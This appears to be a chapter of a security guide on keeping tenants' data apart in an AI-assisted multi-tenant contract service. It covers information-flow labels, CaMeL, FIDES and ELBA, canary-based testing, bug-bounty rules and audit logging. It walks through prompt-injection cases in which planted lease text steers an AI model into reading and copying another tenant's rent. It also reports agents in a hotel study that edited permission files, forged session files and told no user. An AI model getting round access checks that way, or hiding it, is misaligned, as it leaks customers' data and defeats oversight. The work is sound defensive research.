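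## Users and agents that may enter two tenants

A credential that opens only Alder's workspace protects Birch's data as long as nobody needs both workspaces. But a consultant who advises both companies may use one login for them, like the accountant mentioned earlier. If the consultant asks the chat assistant to save a summary of Alder's new lease in the lease's record, the landlord's text in the lease can make the assistant add Birch's rent to the summary.

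### Why the permission checks pass

The consultant's token lists both tenants, so T(caller) is now a set, and a request passes if its tenant is in that set:

| Check | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Backend, at the search | Tenants in the token (alder, birch) with the workspace in the call (birch) | Passes |
| Search filter | Label on each passage (birch) with the workspace searched (birch) | Passes |
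| Backend, at the write | Tenants in the token with the destination (alder) | Passes |
| Record lookup | Owner of the lease's record (alder) with the destination (alder) | Passes |
| Approval fingerprint | Content the consultant approved with content about to be written | Passes if the consultant clicks "approve" |

Each check considers a single read or a single write, and none considers copying the result of one into the other.

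One of the draft checks described earlier catches this, because it compares the tenant of every source the model has read with the tenant of the destination. But a consultant who can open both workspaces may think the refusal is a bug. If a developer responded by exempting such users from the check, the rent would get through.

Access control determines who may read or change a record. The service also needs *information-flow control*, which determines where data may go after someone has legitimately read it. Birch shows the consultant its rent to get advice, but hasn't given the consultant permission to tell Alder.

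### Noninterference

The strictest form of flow control is *noninterference*. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) explains it as the requirement that what an observer sees must not depend on the secret data. For example, the consultant's request could be run twice with only Birch's rent changed, from $10 per square foot to $12. If anyone at Alder can see a difference afterwards, noninterference has failed.

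More formally, let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the service's data that agree on everything Alder may read, and let V(d) be everything people at Alder can see once the assistant has finished. Noninterference requires that

$$V(d_1) = V(d_2)$$

for every such pair. This rules out a paraphrase or a rounded figure as well as an exact copy. It even rules out a comment that appears only when Birch's rent is high.

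Many useful assistants violate noninterference by design. Dongol's example is a calendar assistant that shares its user's free times with anyone who asks for a meeting. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) also considered noninterference too restrictive, since it would forbid almost any visible action after an assistant has read something confidential. They chose a weaker property, explicit secrecy, which prevents an assistant from copying secret data to the wrong place but not from revealing information about that data through its choice of steps.

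Noninterference is a more reasonable goal between tenants than within one. There is ordinarily no reason for Alder's lease record to depend on Birch's rent, but a calendar assistant has to reveal something about its user's calendar to be useful.

### The consultant's request with labels

A service can attach a label to each value and update it as the assistant works, since it can't run every request twice to look for differences. For the contract service, the label needs to record which tenants the value came from and whether untrusted text influenced it. When the assistant combines two values, the label on the result lists the tenants of both, and the result counts as untrusted if either value does.

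The model's output carries the labels of everything in its prompt, because code can't reliably determine which parts influenced the output. A value may enter a tenant's record only if its label contains no other tenant.

| Value | Source tenants | Influenced by untrusted text |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant's request | None | No |
| Landlord's lease | alder | Yes |
| Search call that the model writes after reading the lease | alder | Yes |
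| Search results with Birch's rent | alder, birch | Yes |
| Summary | alder, birch | Yes |

The search results are labeled both "alder" and "birch" because the lease influenced which passages the search returned. When the assistant tries to save the summary in Alder's record, code finds "birch" in the summary's label and blocks the save, regardless of how the model worded the rent.

The service could also refuse the search itself, under a rule that untrusted text may not cause the assistant to open another workspace. This would prevent a smaller leak too. If Birch's administrators can see searches in their workspace, they could learn something about Alder from a query based on Alder's lease.

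Costa and colleagues use a more precise label, the set of people who may read a value. If the consultant combines Alder's lease with Birch's, only people who may read both can see the result, and that may be only the consultant. Every write must then pass the reader comparison described earlier for drafts, so the assistant could answer the consultant in a private chat but couldn't save the same answer in Alder's record. The chat must be private from Alder's administrators too, because they count as readers if they can export it.

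### How CaMeL and FIDES apply labels

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), keeps planted text away from the model that chooses the steps. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program, which an interpreter then runs. A separate reading model processes untrusted documents but has no tools. For the consultant, the program might be:

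```
lease   = read_document("warehouse lease", workspace = alder)
summary = reading_model("Summarise this lease", lease)
save(alder_record, summary)
```

The planning model finishes writing this program before the service opens the lease, so the landlord can't use the lease to add a search of Birch's contracts. The landlord's text can still distort the summary.

CaMeL needs labels when the user's own request involves both clients, such as "compare my clients' rents and put the result in Alder's record". *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, explains that each value carries a record of its sources and permitted readers, and that a policy checks these before each tool call. The policy would let the program read both leases but block it from writing the result to Alder's record.

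Some tasks don't fit this design. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that the planning model can't choose the steps if they are written in the untrusted document. A consultant who asks the assistant to work through the landlord's checklist would have this problem.

FIDES, a Microsoft design described by Costa and colleagues, lets the planning model work step by step. It stores untrusted results in variables and gives the planning model only their names. The planning model can pass a variable to a tool or have an isolated model answer a question about it. It can also open the variable, but the conversation then counts as untrusted and the policy blocks later calls that need a trusted decision.

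FIDES can make an exception for very short answers, such as yes or no, because they leave little room for an injection. This exception would be a mistake for tenant labels, because a short answer can still reveal another tenant's data. For example, Alder shouldn't learn whether Birch's rent is higher than its own, and ten yes-or-no questions can single out one rent among 1,024 possible values.

### What the tests found

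Researchers tested both designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, travel, banking and messaging. The 2025 scores are mostly of historical interest because the models were much weaker than current ones. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended assistant, and that no attacks of the kind it was designed to stop succeeded. Costa and colleagues found that 152 attacks succeeded against a basic assistant on GPT-4o, 21 against FIDES without policy checks, and none against FIDES with them.

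In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) repeated the messaging tasks with newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.4. They compared CaMeL with their own system, ELBA, in which the assistant writes programs in a language whose compiler rejects forbidden operations. ELBA also tracks labels while a program runs. Unlike CaMeL's planning model, an ELBA assistant can read some data before deciding what to do next.

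| Design and test | Tasks completed with policy checks | Tasks completed without them |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES on GPT-4o, all four applications | 41% to 59% | 50% to 65% |
| CaMeL on 2026 models, messaging only | 19% to 29% | 62% to 81% |
| ELBA on 2026 models, messaging only | 38% to 48% | 67% to 86% |

The messaging scores aren't directly comparable with CaMeL's earlier 77%, which covers all four applications. But they show how much a policy can lower scores even when the model is good.

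The benchmark's attacks have also become too easy to resist. Every model that Zhou and colleagues tested resisted all of them without any policy. They therefore simulated a worst case, in which the injection had already succeeded, by giving the part of ELBA that reads data the attacker's instructions and no others. Depending on the model, 16% to 42% of attacks then reached their goal without policies, while none did in 2,940 runs with policies.

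ELBA's result is stronger evidence than an ordinary attack score because it doesn't depend on how persuasive the attacker's text is, though it does depend on correct labels and policies. Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have tested most such designs only against fixed lists of attacks, and that the same kind of testing made earlier defences look better than they were.

Other work from 2026 found gaps in CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. A user then asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. The coordinating agent handled the summary as untrusted data but pasted it into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as a trusted instruction from its user, so it also emailed the data to an outsider.

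Sending instructions and data between agents separately fixed this. On the paper's benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it independently, and 0.0% with the fix. The fixed version completes fewer tasks, though the loss is modest for the strongest models.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports leaks in CaMeL's label tracking. Suppose a program starts with the note "rent is high" and changes it to "rent is low" only if Birch's rent is under some limit. If the rent is over the limit, the program skips the change and CaMeL never marks the note as dependent on Birch's data, although the unchanged note reveals that the rent is high. CaMeL also reruns programs that its policy has refused, from a loop that its labels don't cover. Whether the policy refuses can depend on secret data, so repeated attempts can reveal a secret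 one bit at a time.

Garby and colleagues built an alternative and gave a computer-checked proof that every program in their language satisfies a form of noninterference. Like most such guarantees, this one doesn't cover what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes. Attacks on their assistant succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The assistant completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. Turning those checks on halved CaMeL's score.

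More realistic tasks are harder for all of these designs. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with longer tasks and some helpful instructions inside the data, found that nearly all defences that had near-perfect scores elsewhere did poorly. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's tasks with any model, and no attack succeeded. Because an assistant can block every attack by doing nothing, an attack rate isn't useful to a provider without a completion rate.

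### Simpler rules

A provider that doesn't want to track labels through every step can instead use Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which considers only three properties of an assistant: whether it processes untrustworthy input, can reach private data or sensitive systems, and can change something or communicate externally. An assistant with all three in one session shouldn't work without supervision, such as human approval.

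The consultant's assistant has all three, so the rule flags it. But the rule also flags the harmless job of reading Alder's lease and saving a summary for Alder, because it doesn't depend on whose data the assistant holds. A reviewer would have to approve every summary, and that approval is weak protection against a leak between tenants. Meta acknowledges that background processes are hard to fit into the rule.

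Another option is to take tools away once the assistant has read something untrusted. Dongol proved that an injection can't add any leaks if the service permanently removes every tool the injection could use, no later than the first untrusted read. The proof covers assistants that fix their plan in advance and injections that each trigger one call. An assistant under this rule couldn't save a summary of the lease.

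The contract service could remove access to only the other workspaces and let the assistant continue in Alder's. It would have to do this before the assistant opens the lease, because the injection could take effect before a later restriction. Even then, the restriction would come too late if the consultant had already asked about Birch in the same conversation. Choosing the workspace at the start is simpler.

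Under a rule of *one workspace per session*, the consultant picks Alder from a menu and gets a credential that works only for Alder, even though their account can also open Birch, so the landlord's injected search for Birch's rent fails. The consultant must start another session to work for Birch. Neither the model nor a link in a document may change the workspace.

Like a background run, the new session has to start with an empty context. Arceo and Narsing warn that conversations keep earlier content without rechecking it against the access policy at each turn. The service must not carry over messages, attached files, stored variables or anything the assistant saved to its long-term memory.

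| Rule | Landlord's injection | Ordinary summary for Alder | Private comparison of both clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of Two | Stopped only if the reviewer notices | Needs approval | Allowed if the assistant can't write or send anything |
| One workspace per session | Search of Birch refused | Allowed | Not possible |
| Tenant labels | Write to Alder refused | Allowed | Allowed |

For most providers, one workspace per session is the best default. It needs no label tracking inside the session, and it uses the credentials described earlier for people with two memberships. Labels are worth the effort when customers need tasks that span two workspaces. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) likewise recommends adding labels to least-privilege access, which gives each program only the permissions it needs.

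### When labels block too much

Labels tend to spread, which security researchers call *label creep*. If an assistant reads one Birch document early in a long conversation, everything it writes afterwards carries the label "birch", even text that has nothing to do with Birch. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied calls to language models in more than 2,000 families of open-source projects and found that 12% to 14% of the inputs didn't affect the output. A cautious system still adds those inputs' labels to the output.

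Their tool, Sightline, examines which parts of the prompt the model attended to. In a test with an agent, it removed about half of these unnecessary labels. The researchers can set it to miss about 1% of the inputs that affected the output. That may be acceptable for sorting Alder's own documents, but between tenants, a missed input could be Birch's rent, which would then affect the output without its label.

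FlowSeal, described in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026), also gives up some certainty in return for fewer refusals. It labels records by owner and checks every call that writes or shares data. Where needed, a separate model compares the proposed text with the protected records. The assistant still leaked up to 3.3% of protected items, depending on the test, and completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. These tests involved people who manipulated the assistant in conversation, not prompt injection.

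The objection is weaker for tenant labels than for trust labels. Most employees belong to one tenant, so everything they access has the same tenant label and the rule never blocks them. Many of the failures in FIDES's tests came from trust labels. In the banking tasks, for example, the assistant had to follow instructions in a file, and reading the file made the conversation untrusted. AgentDojo wasn't built around separate customers, so its scores don't measure how many tasks a tenant rule alone would block.

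Better planning can also reduce the need for human approval. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, built on top of FIDES, that receives the policy and the labels and plans around them. On one model, it completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. The agent can also ask the user to vouch for a document once instead of approving each of ten actions the document calls for.

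### Work that needs both clients

A consultant may have good reasons to combine clients' data. They might want to know which client has the better lease, or Alder might be about to rent space from Birch. The service can give the consultant a private workspace that neither client can read for such comparisons. It could also, as Zhou and colleagues suggest, run one agent per customer, each limited to that customer's data and reporting only to the consultant.

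If a result has to go to Alder, someone with authority at Birch must release it. The consultant's own request is not enough, though developers might assume it is. In FIDES, a policy can allow an otherwise forbidden disclosure if the decision came from a trusted context. That makes sense when users share their own employer's data, but here the trusted context would show only that the consultant wanted to disclose the rent, not that Birch agreed.

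The release should cover one exact text and one destination. Kolluri and colleagues left a general "make this public" option out of their agent because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the situation. A statistic can also need a release. If the consultant gives Alder the average of the two clients' rents, Alder can double it and subtract its own rent to get Birch's.

Writing these rules also takes work. *AutoDojo* skipped CaMeL on AgentDyn's tasks because CaMeL would have needed extensive policies for each application. The basic tenant rule is an exception: no write may contain another tenant's data without that tenant's release. The provider can write this rule once for all customers and leave choices about internal notes and comment threads to each customer.

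Getting the labels right is harder. Narisetty and colleagues point out that most systems trust whatever the user types, so they wrongly label an outsider's text as trusted when a user pastes it in. If the consultant copies Birch's rent into an Alder session by hand, the service will likewise mislabel it "alder". A missing label is also dangerous if the system treats unlabelled data as trusted, which is another reason to refuse drafts of unknown origin.

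### Support staff, outside agents and guests

The provider's support engineers may have access to every customer's data. Suppose Alder reports a failed import, and an engineer asks the assistant whether other customers have had the same problem. The assistant finds a similar ticket from Birch and quotes its error message, which includes a contract title, in the reply to Alder. This leak requires no injection, but Alder's ticket could also contain one, as in the support-desk attack that Cato demonstrated.

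The service can open a separate session for each ticket, with a temporary credential for the customer who filed it. Engineers can describe recurring problems in an internal guide that contains no customer data, and the assistant can use that guide in any session. An engineer who needs to compare customers can do so in a private workspace, under the same rule as the consultant.

An outside agent is harder to control. The consultant's firm might connect its own assistant to both workspaces, with a correct token for each. Gaire and colleagues describe how a Model Context Protocol client can connect to several servers at once and present one combined list of tools. The contract service receives a valid request to read Birch's lease and later a valid request to write to Alder's record. It can't detect whether the write request contains data from the lease, because the text passed through software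 that the provider doesn't run. The provider could require labels to travel with the data, but the firm's software would have to preserve them. Without such labels, customers who want a strict boundary have to forbid these connections for people with access to other tenants.

Guests cause a different problem, because tenant labels may not distinguish them from employees. In the earlier example, the tenant rule would allow an internal Alder note to be copied to a place where the landlord can read it. Reader labels would prevent this.

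Inviting a guest can also leak data. The assistant may have saved an internal figure in the lease's record last month, when only employees could read it. If Alder invites the landlord today, the landlord sees that figure even if the assistant writes nothing more. The service therefore must store the reader labels with the saved content and compare them with the guest's permissions before it accepts the invitation.

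## Testing for the flaw without touching another customer's data

A provider that adds these checks still has to test whether they work. A safe test uses two fictitious customers. The tester uploads a planted lease to one customer's workspace and sees whether the assistant reveals the other's rent. Running the same test between real customers, such as Alder and Birch, could expose Birch's rent and so cause the breach the tester was looking for.

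### Two workspaces that the tester owns

The tester creates two workspaces, Cedar and Dogwood, to stand in for Alder and Birch. OWASP's *Testing for Insecure Direct Object References (OTG-AUTHZ-004)* recommends having at least two users who own different objects, so that the tester doesn't have to guess identifiers. Guessing is also risky because a correct guess may open a real customer's record.

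Each workspace contains *canary records*, harmless, invented records each with a unique random value. If the random contract reference from a Dogwood lease turns up in Cedar, it must have come from Dogwood. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) describes canaries as values that an honest participant has no reason to see. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) ends each canary with six random letters and digits, giving about 2.2 billion possible endings. It puts the canary where a real password or key would be, then searches nine output channels for it. In the contract service, the tester should search at least the answers, drafts, notifications and logs.

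A contract reference makes a better canary than a rent figure, which the model may convert or round. The model may leave the reference out of its summary, so the tester also has to check the passages the search returned. Each run needs new canaries, because text left over from an earlier test may look like a new leak.

Testers should use invented records even if they have permission to use real ones, because an assistant built on a hosted model sends the records to the model's developer. In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) tested agents on their own company's hotel-management system. Their earlier tests sent reservation numbers and hotel names to outside model providers, but they replaced these with aliases for the later tests.

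The planted lease doesn't need a damaging instruction either. It can ask the assistant to put a particular nonsense word in the summary. If the word appears, the model is following text in the document. To test the search, the tester changes the instruction to request a lookup of Dogwood's canary. The provider's engineers can do all this in a test environment that saves drafts but doesn't commit them.

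### Where each test stops

The tester should examine each link separately and stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient:

| Link | Last observation the tester needs | Stop before |
|---|---|---|
| Model follows the document | The nonsense word appears in Cedar's summary | Giving any instruction with a real effect |
| Injected text steers the search | A job for Cedar writes a tool call with Dogwood's identifier | Trying an identifier from outside the two test workspaces |
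| Backend trusts the identifier | The response contains Dogwood's canary | Reading more records or listing the workspace |
| Draft mixes two tenants | Cedar's draft contains Dogwood's canary | Approving the draft |
| Commit lacks a tenant check | The test environment accepts one write to a Cedar test record | Committing anything in production |

To test the last link, the provider's engineers have to enable commits for a single test record and restore the record afterwards. An outside researcher should stop at the draft. The researcher also can't see the assistant's tool calls, so the canary's appearance in Cedar has to serve as evidence both that the search was steered and that the backend check is missing.

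If a real customer's data appears, the tester must stop immediately, even if they haven't proven the link they were testing. Such data could appear if the backend ignores the workspace identifier and searches every workspace.

### What bug bounty rules allow

Many companies publish rules for outside researchers, and some pay them for the flaws they find. In mid-2026, three providers all prohibited researchers from accessing other customers' data, but their rules differed on how much a researcher could do to confirm a flaw.

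Microsoft encourages researchers to create trial tenants for cross-tenant tests. It forbids any use of a flaw beyond the initial proof of concept. A researcher who accidentally reaches someone else's data has to stop, notify Microsoft, delete the data and mention the access in the report.

Atlassian lets customers test their own instances without asking first and requires them to report a suspected flaw within 24 hours. If they find a possible way into another customer's data, they must not try it to confirm that it works. The safest evidence is therefore a canary in a second instance that the tester owns.

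Ory, which runs a shared login service, requires written approval before a penetration test. Under its policy, work on a cross-tenant flaw "must stop at proof of concept" and the tester must report the flaw immediately.

Atlassian and Ory also require permission before a researcher publishes. Atlassian rejects requests to disclose flaws it hasn't fixed. This protects customers while engineers work on a fix, but leaves researchers without an approved way to warn customers if the company stops responding. According to PromptArmor, Atlassian stopped responding before PromptArmor published its Rovo attack.

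Prompt injection sometimes falls under a separate programme. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a bounty for AI safety problems, which accepts injections by third parties if they work at least 50% of the time. A lease whose injection works once in 200 attempts would not qualify, though it could still cause a serious breach. OpenAI sends reports of access beyond a user's permissions to its older security programme, so a researcher who finds both an injection and a missing tenant check may have to follow two sets of rules. Tests of connectors must also comply with the terms of any other company involved.

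HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, offers them two standard promises not to take legal action against good-faith researchers. The promise covering ordinary security research is on by default in new programmes, but companies must opt in to the one covering AI research. Neither promise changes which systems a researcher may test.

### Testing the backend without the assistant

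A tester who works only through the assistant may mistake a cautious model for a secure backend. Baig and colleagues gave agents a tool that took a hotel identifier from the model. The user had access to three hotels but was working on one. In 41 trials, the user asked for another hotel's figures under an ordinary business pretext. The agents requested the data in 26 trials, and the server supplied it every time. In the other 15, all on versions of GPT-5.6, the agents declined, so someone who tested only those models would not have seen the server leak data.

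An instruction in the prompt can also hide the problem. Claude Opus 5 retrieved the other hotel's figures in all 18 of its trials. When the researchers added an instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data, it retrieved them in none of 18 trials, although the server was the same.

The tester should therefore send the backend the request that a hijacked model would send, using a valid Cedar credential but Dogwood's identifier. This test needs no injection text and gives the same result each time, as long as the code and data don't change.

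Fetching records directly also finds flaws that a search can partly conceal. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) planted canaries in a service that stores memories for groups of AI agents. Searches returned records from outside the searcher's scope in 72 of 164 forbidden cases. The researchers then gave an agent a credential that should have confined it to its own group, but it could still open another group's record by number because the code behind that function checked only the tenant. The provider fixed the flaw the next day, and the service then refused all 36 forbidden reads and allowed all 36 permitted ones.

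A broken server that returns nothing also passes every test for leaks, so the tester needs to confirm that Dogwood's own user can find the canary before treating its absence from Cedar's results as a success.

### The test table

For the contract service, the tester signs in as a Cedar user and also starts a background run for Cedar. Each sends the following eight requests, which makes 16 cases:

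| Workspace in the request | Owner of the record | Action | Cedar user's session | Background run for Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Cedar | Read | Allow | Allow |
| Cedar | Cedar | Write | Allow, if the user may edit the record | Save a draft only |
| Cedar | Dogwood | Read | "Not found" | "Not found" |
| Cedar | Dogwood | Write | "Not found", record unchanged | "Not found", no draft |
| Dogwood | Cedar | Read | Refuse, wrong workspace | Refuse, end the run and alert |
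| Dogwood | Cedar | Write | Refuse, record unchanged | Refuse, end the run and alert |
| Dogwood | Dogwood | Read | Refuse, wrong workspace | Refuse, end the run and alert |
| Dogwood | Dogwood | Write | Refuse, record unchanged | Refuse, end the run and alert |

With its current service account, the contract service would fail the Dogwood rows in the last column. The rows that combine Cedar's workspace with Dogwood's record would catch a flaw like PraisonAI's. If the developers have removed the workspace parameter, the Dogwood rows test whether the service rejects an unexpected value. The tester should repeat the table for every function that accepts an identifier, and then swap the two workspaces. Testing every function matters because Grackle's tools behaved differently from one another even within a single file.

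OWASP's *Authorization Testing Automation Cheat Sheet* recommends keeping such a table in a machine-readable file and testing every new release against it. OWASP says most authorization problems appear when developers add or change a feature without considering its effect on access. In its example, each row lists the response codes for allowed access (200) and denied access (403).

A response code isn't enough for tenant tests, because a search can return 200 whether the list is empty, as it should be, or contains Dogwood's canary. After each forbidden write, the tester should sign in to Dogwood and check the record, because a service can report an error and still save the change, as BigQuery did.

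The test program can also be wrong. Baig and colleagues found that an earlier version of one of their checks always recorded the same verdict, whatever the database returned. A tester can catch this by removing a tenant check in the test environment and confirming that the test fails.

### The leakage rate and what a zero means

Arceo and Narsing define the *cross-tenant leakage rate* as the share of cross-tenant probes that return at least one unauthorized passage:

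$$\text{leakage rate} = \frac{\text{cross-tenant probes that leak}}{\text{all cross-tenant probes}}$$

If a service can also write data, a probe should count as a leak when it changes another customer's record or puts another customer's data in a draft. Arceo and Narsing also report the share of all requests that return unauthorized data. That figure is easier to misread because adding ordinary requests to the test lowers it without making the service safer.

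A measured zero still leaves room for leaks, as it did in the tests of models. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on small medical trials, gives the exact form of the 3/n limit used there. It sets (1 − π)ⁿ, the chance of seeing no leaks in n independent probes at a true rate of π, equal to 5%. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is then:

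$$\pi_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Independent probes without a leak | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 90 | 3.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first two rows match the sizes of Arceo and Narsing's injection and cross-tenant tests. The formula assumes that the probes are a fair sample of the requests that matter, which is hard to achieve. Three hundred searches don't test a record lookup that runs different code, and 300 rewordings of one question provide an amount of evidence closer to that of one probe than that of 300 independent probes.

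*Governed Shared Memory* shows how much the choice of probes can matter. In one experiment, agents searched for another group's records 80 times and found none, which gives an upper limit of 4.6% on the leak rate by the paper's slightly more cautious method. In the canary test on the same service, 44% of forbidden searches leaked.

The rate is most useful for behavior that varies between attempts, such as whether a model follows an injection. For a backend check, a single leak proves the fault, and repeating an identical request adds little.

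### Reviewing the rule in code

Reading the code can show whether any route to the data avoids the tenant check, which no number of probes can. Baig and colleagues wrote a program to analyse their server's source code and found that every tool that used the database went through the one component that adds the tenant condition. They contrast two results from their experiment. The prompt instruction produced no leaks in 33 trials across two model families, which is compatible with a true leak rate of about 10%. Removing the hotel parameter from the tool also produced no leaks through the tool, but that result isn't an estimate, because a valid call can no longer name a hotel.

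Even so, agents obtained another hotel's data in 12 of the 56 business-pretext trials without that parameter. The test system kept the user's permitted hotel in an ordinary file. These agents could run other commands on the computer, so they edited the file or created a new one, then called the tool again. None of them told the user. The argument about the tool was correct, but it didn't cover the file. The company's production design keeps this value in a signed token, which prevents this workaround.

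Code analysis can also rely on a wrong description of the database. The company's hand-written list of tables had three errors, one of which made the server return deleted records. The developers found the errors by comparing the list with the live database, and now repeat the comparison on every test run. A provider needs both code analysis, to show that every function uses the check, and the test table, to show that the check works on the running system.

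### What the 2026 benchmarks leave out

No benchmark described here covers the full chain from a planted document to a cross-tenant write. Baig and colleagues come closest. In some trials, they hid an instruction in a guest's note that the tool returned, and they checked which hotels' data the server supplied. But they tested only reads, and their user had permission to open all three hotels' data. Their main experiment therefore resembles the consultant's case more than the landlord's attack on a shared service account.

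Arceo and Narsing test cross-tenant searches, but not planted documents or writes. *Governed Shared Memory* tests boundaries between groups of agents inside one tenant, and its canary test includes no attacker instructions. Zhang and colleagues give each department a separate model and store, so their setup doesn't test whether a shared backend selects the right tenant. *AgentLeak* (2026) is much larger, with 1,000 scenarios, but it measures whether private information leaks through the channels between cooperating agents, not whether a backend keeps customers' data separate.

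A good result on any of these benchmarks can't replace the test table, because a benchmark uses its own tools and database, and the missing check may be in one function of the provider's code.

### Logging three tenants

Tests examine one version of a service, so the provider also has to watch for mismatches in production. For each request, the backend should log the tenant in the credential, the tenant in the request and the tenant that owns the object, and alert an engineer if they differ:

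| Event | Credential's tenant | Requested tenant | Object's tenant | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary for Alder | alder | alder | alder | No |
| Landlord's search, with a credential for Alder | alder | birch | birch | Yes |
| Alder's workspace with Birch's record number | alder | alder | birch | Yes |
| Consultant reads Birch's rent | alder, birch | birch | birch | No |
| Consultant's assistant writes it to Alder's record | alder, birch | alder | alder | No |
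| Thief uses a stolen Birch credential | birch | birch | birch | No |

Until the provider replaces the shared service account, it can log the job's workspace in place of the credential's tenant.

The wrong record number takes some extra work to detect because a secure lookup finds nothing under Alder's label and doesn't show that Birch owns the record. The logging code needs a separate lookup that returns only the owner's label, and it never passes that label to the original caller.

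The log must also list every table a query reads. In the hotel system, bookings refer to a shared register of guests, and one such link led to another tenant's record in 15.72% of rows. An earlier version of the log listed only the first table in each query, so it would not have shown a leak through the guest register.

The consultant's two requests look normal because each one stays within the consultant's permissions. Baig and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own log, where a query for the wrong tenant looks like a correct one if the user is allowed to open both. If the service limits each session to one workspace, the credential contains only "alder" and the search for Birch's rent raises an alert. Otherwise, the log has to connect the read to the later write by recording a session number and the tenant of every source the model has read. An alert on that combination will also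 flag some legitimate comparisons, and it can't detect a copy that passes through an outside agent.

A stolen credential is harder to spot because the log attributes the thief's actions to the victim. In the hotel experiment, some agents used a session file from a neighbouring trial, and the log attributed the leak to that trial. The researchers found the mistake by comparing times, since each trial's calls should have fallen within a few minutes. They also had to correct their detector for forged session files. It found only five of the 12 forgeries because it looked for files in unexpected places, and the other seven agents had edited their original file. The researchers found all 12 by checking which hotel was in force at each call.

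In production, the provider can also keep a canary record in a workspace that no customer uses, and scan answers and drafts in other workspaces for its random value. This may catch a leak in which all three logged tenants match, for instance when a document has the wrong label or the service reuses a saved answer for the wrong customer. It works only if the faulty code picks up the canary and the model copies its value exactly.
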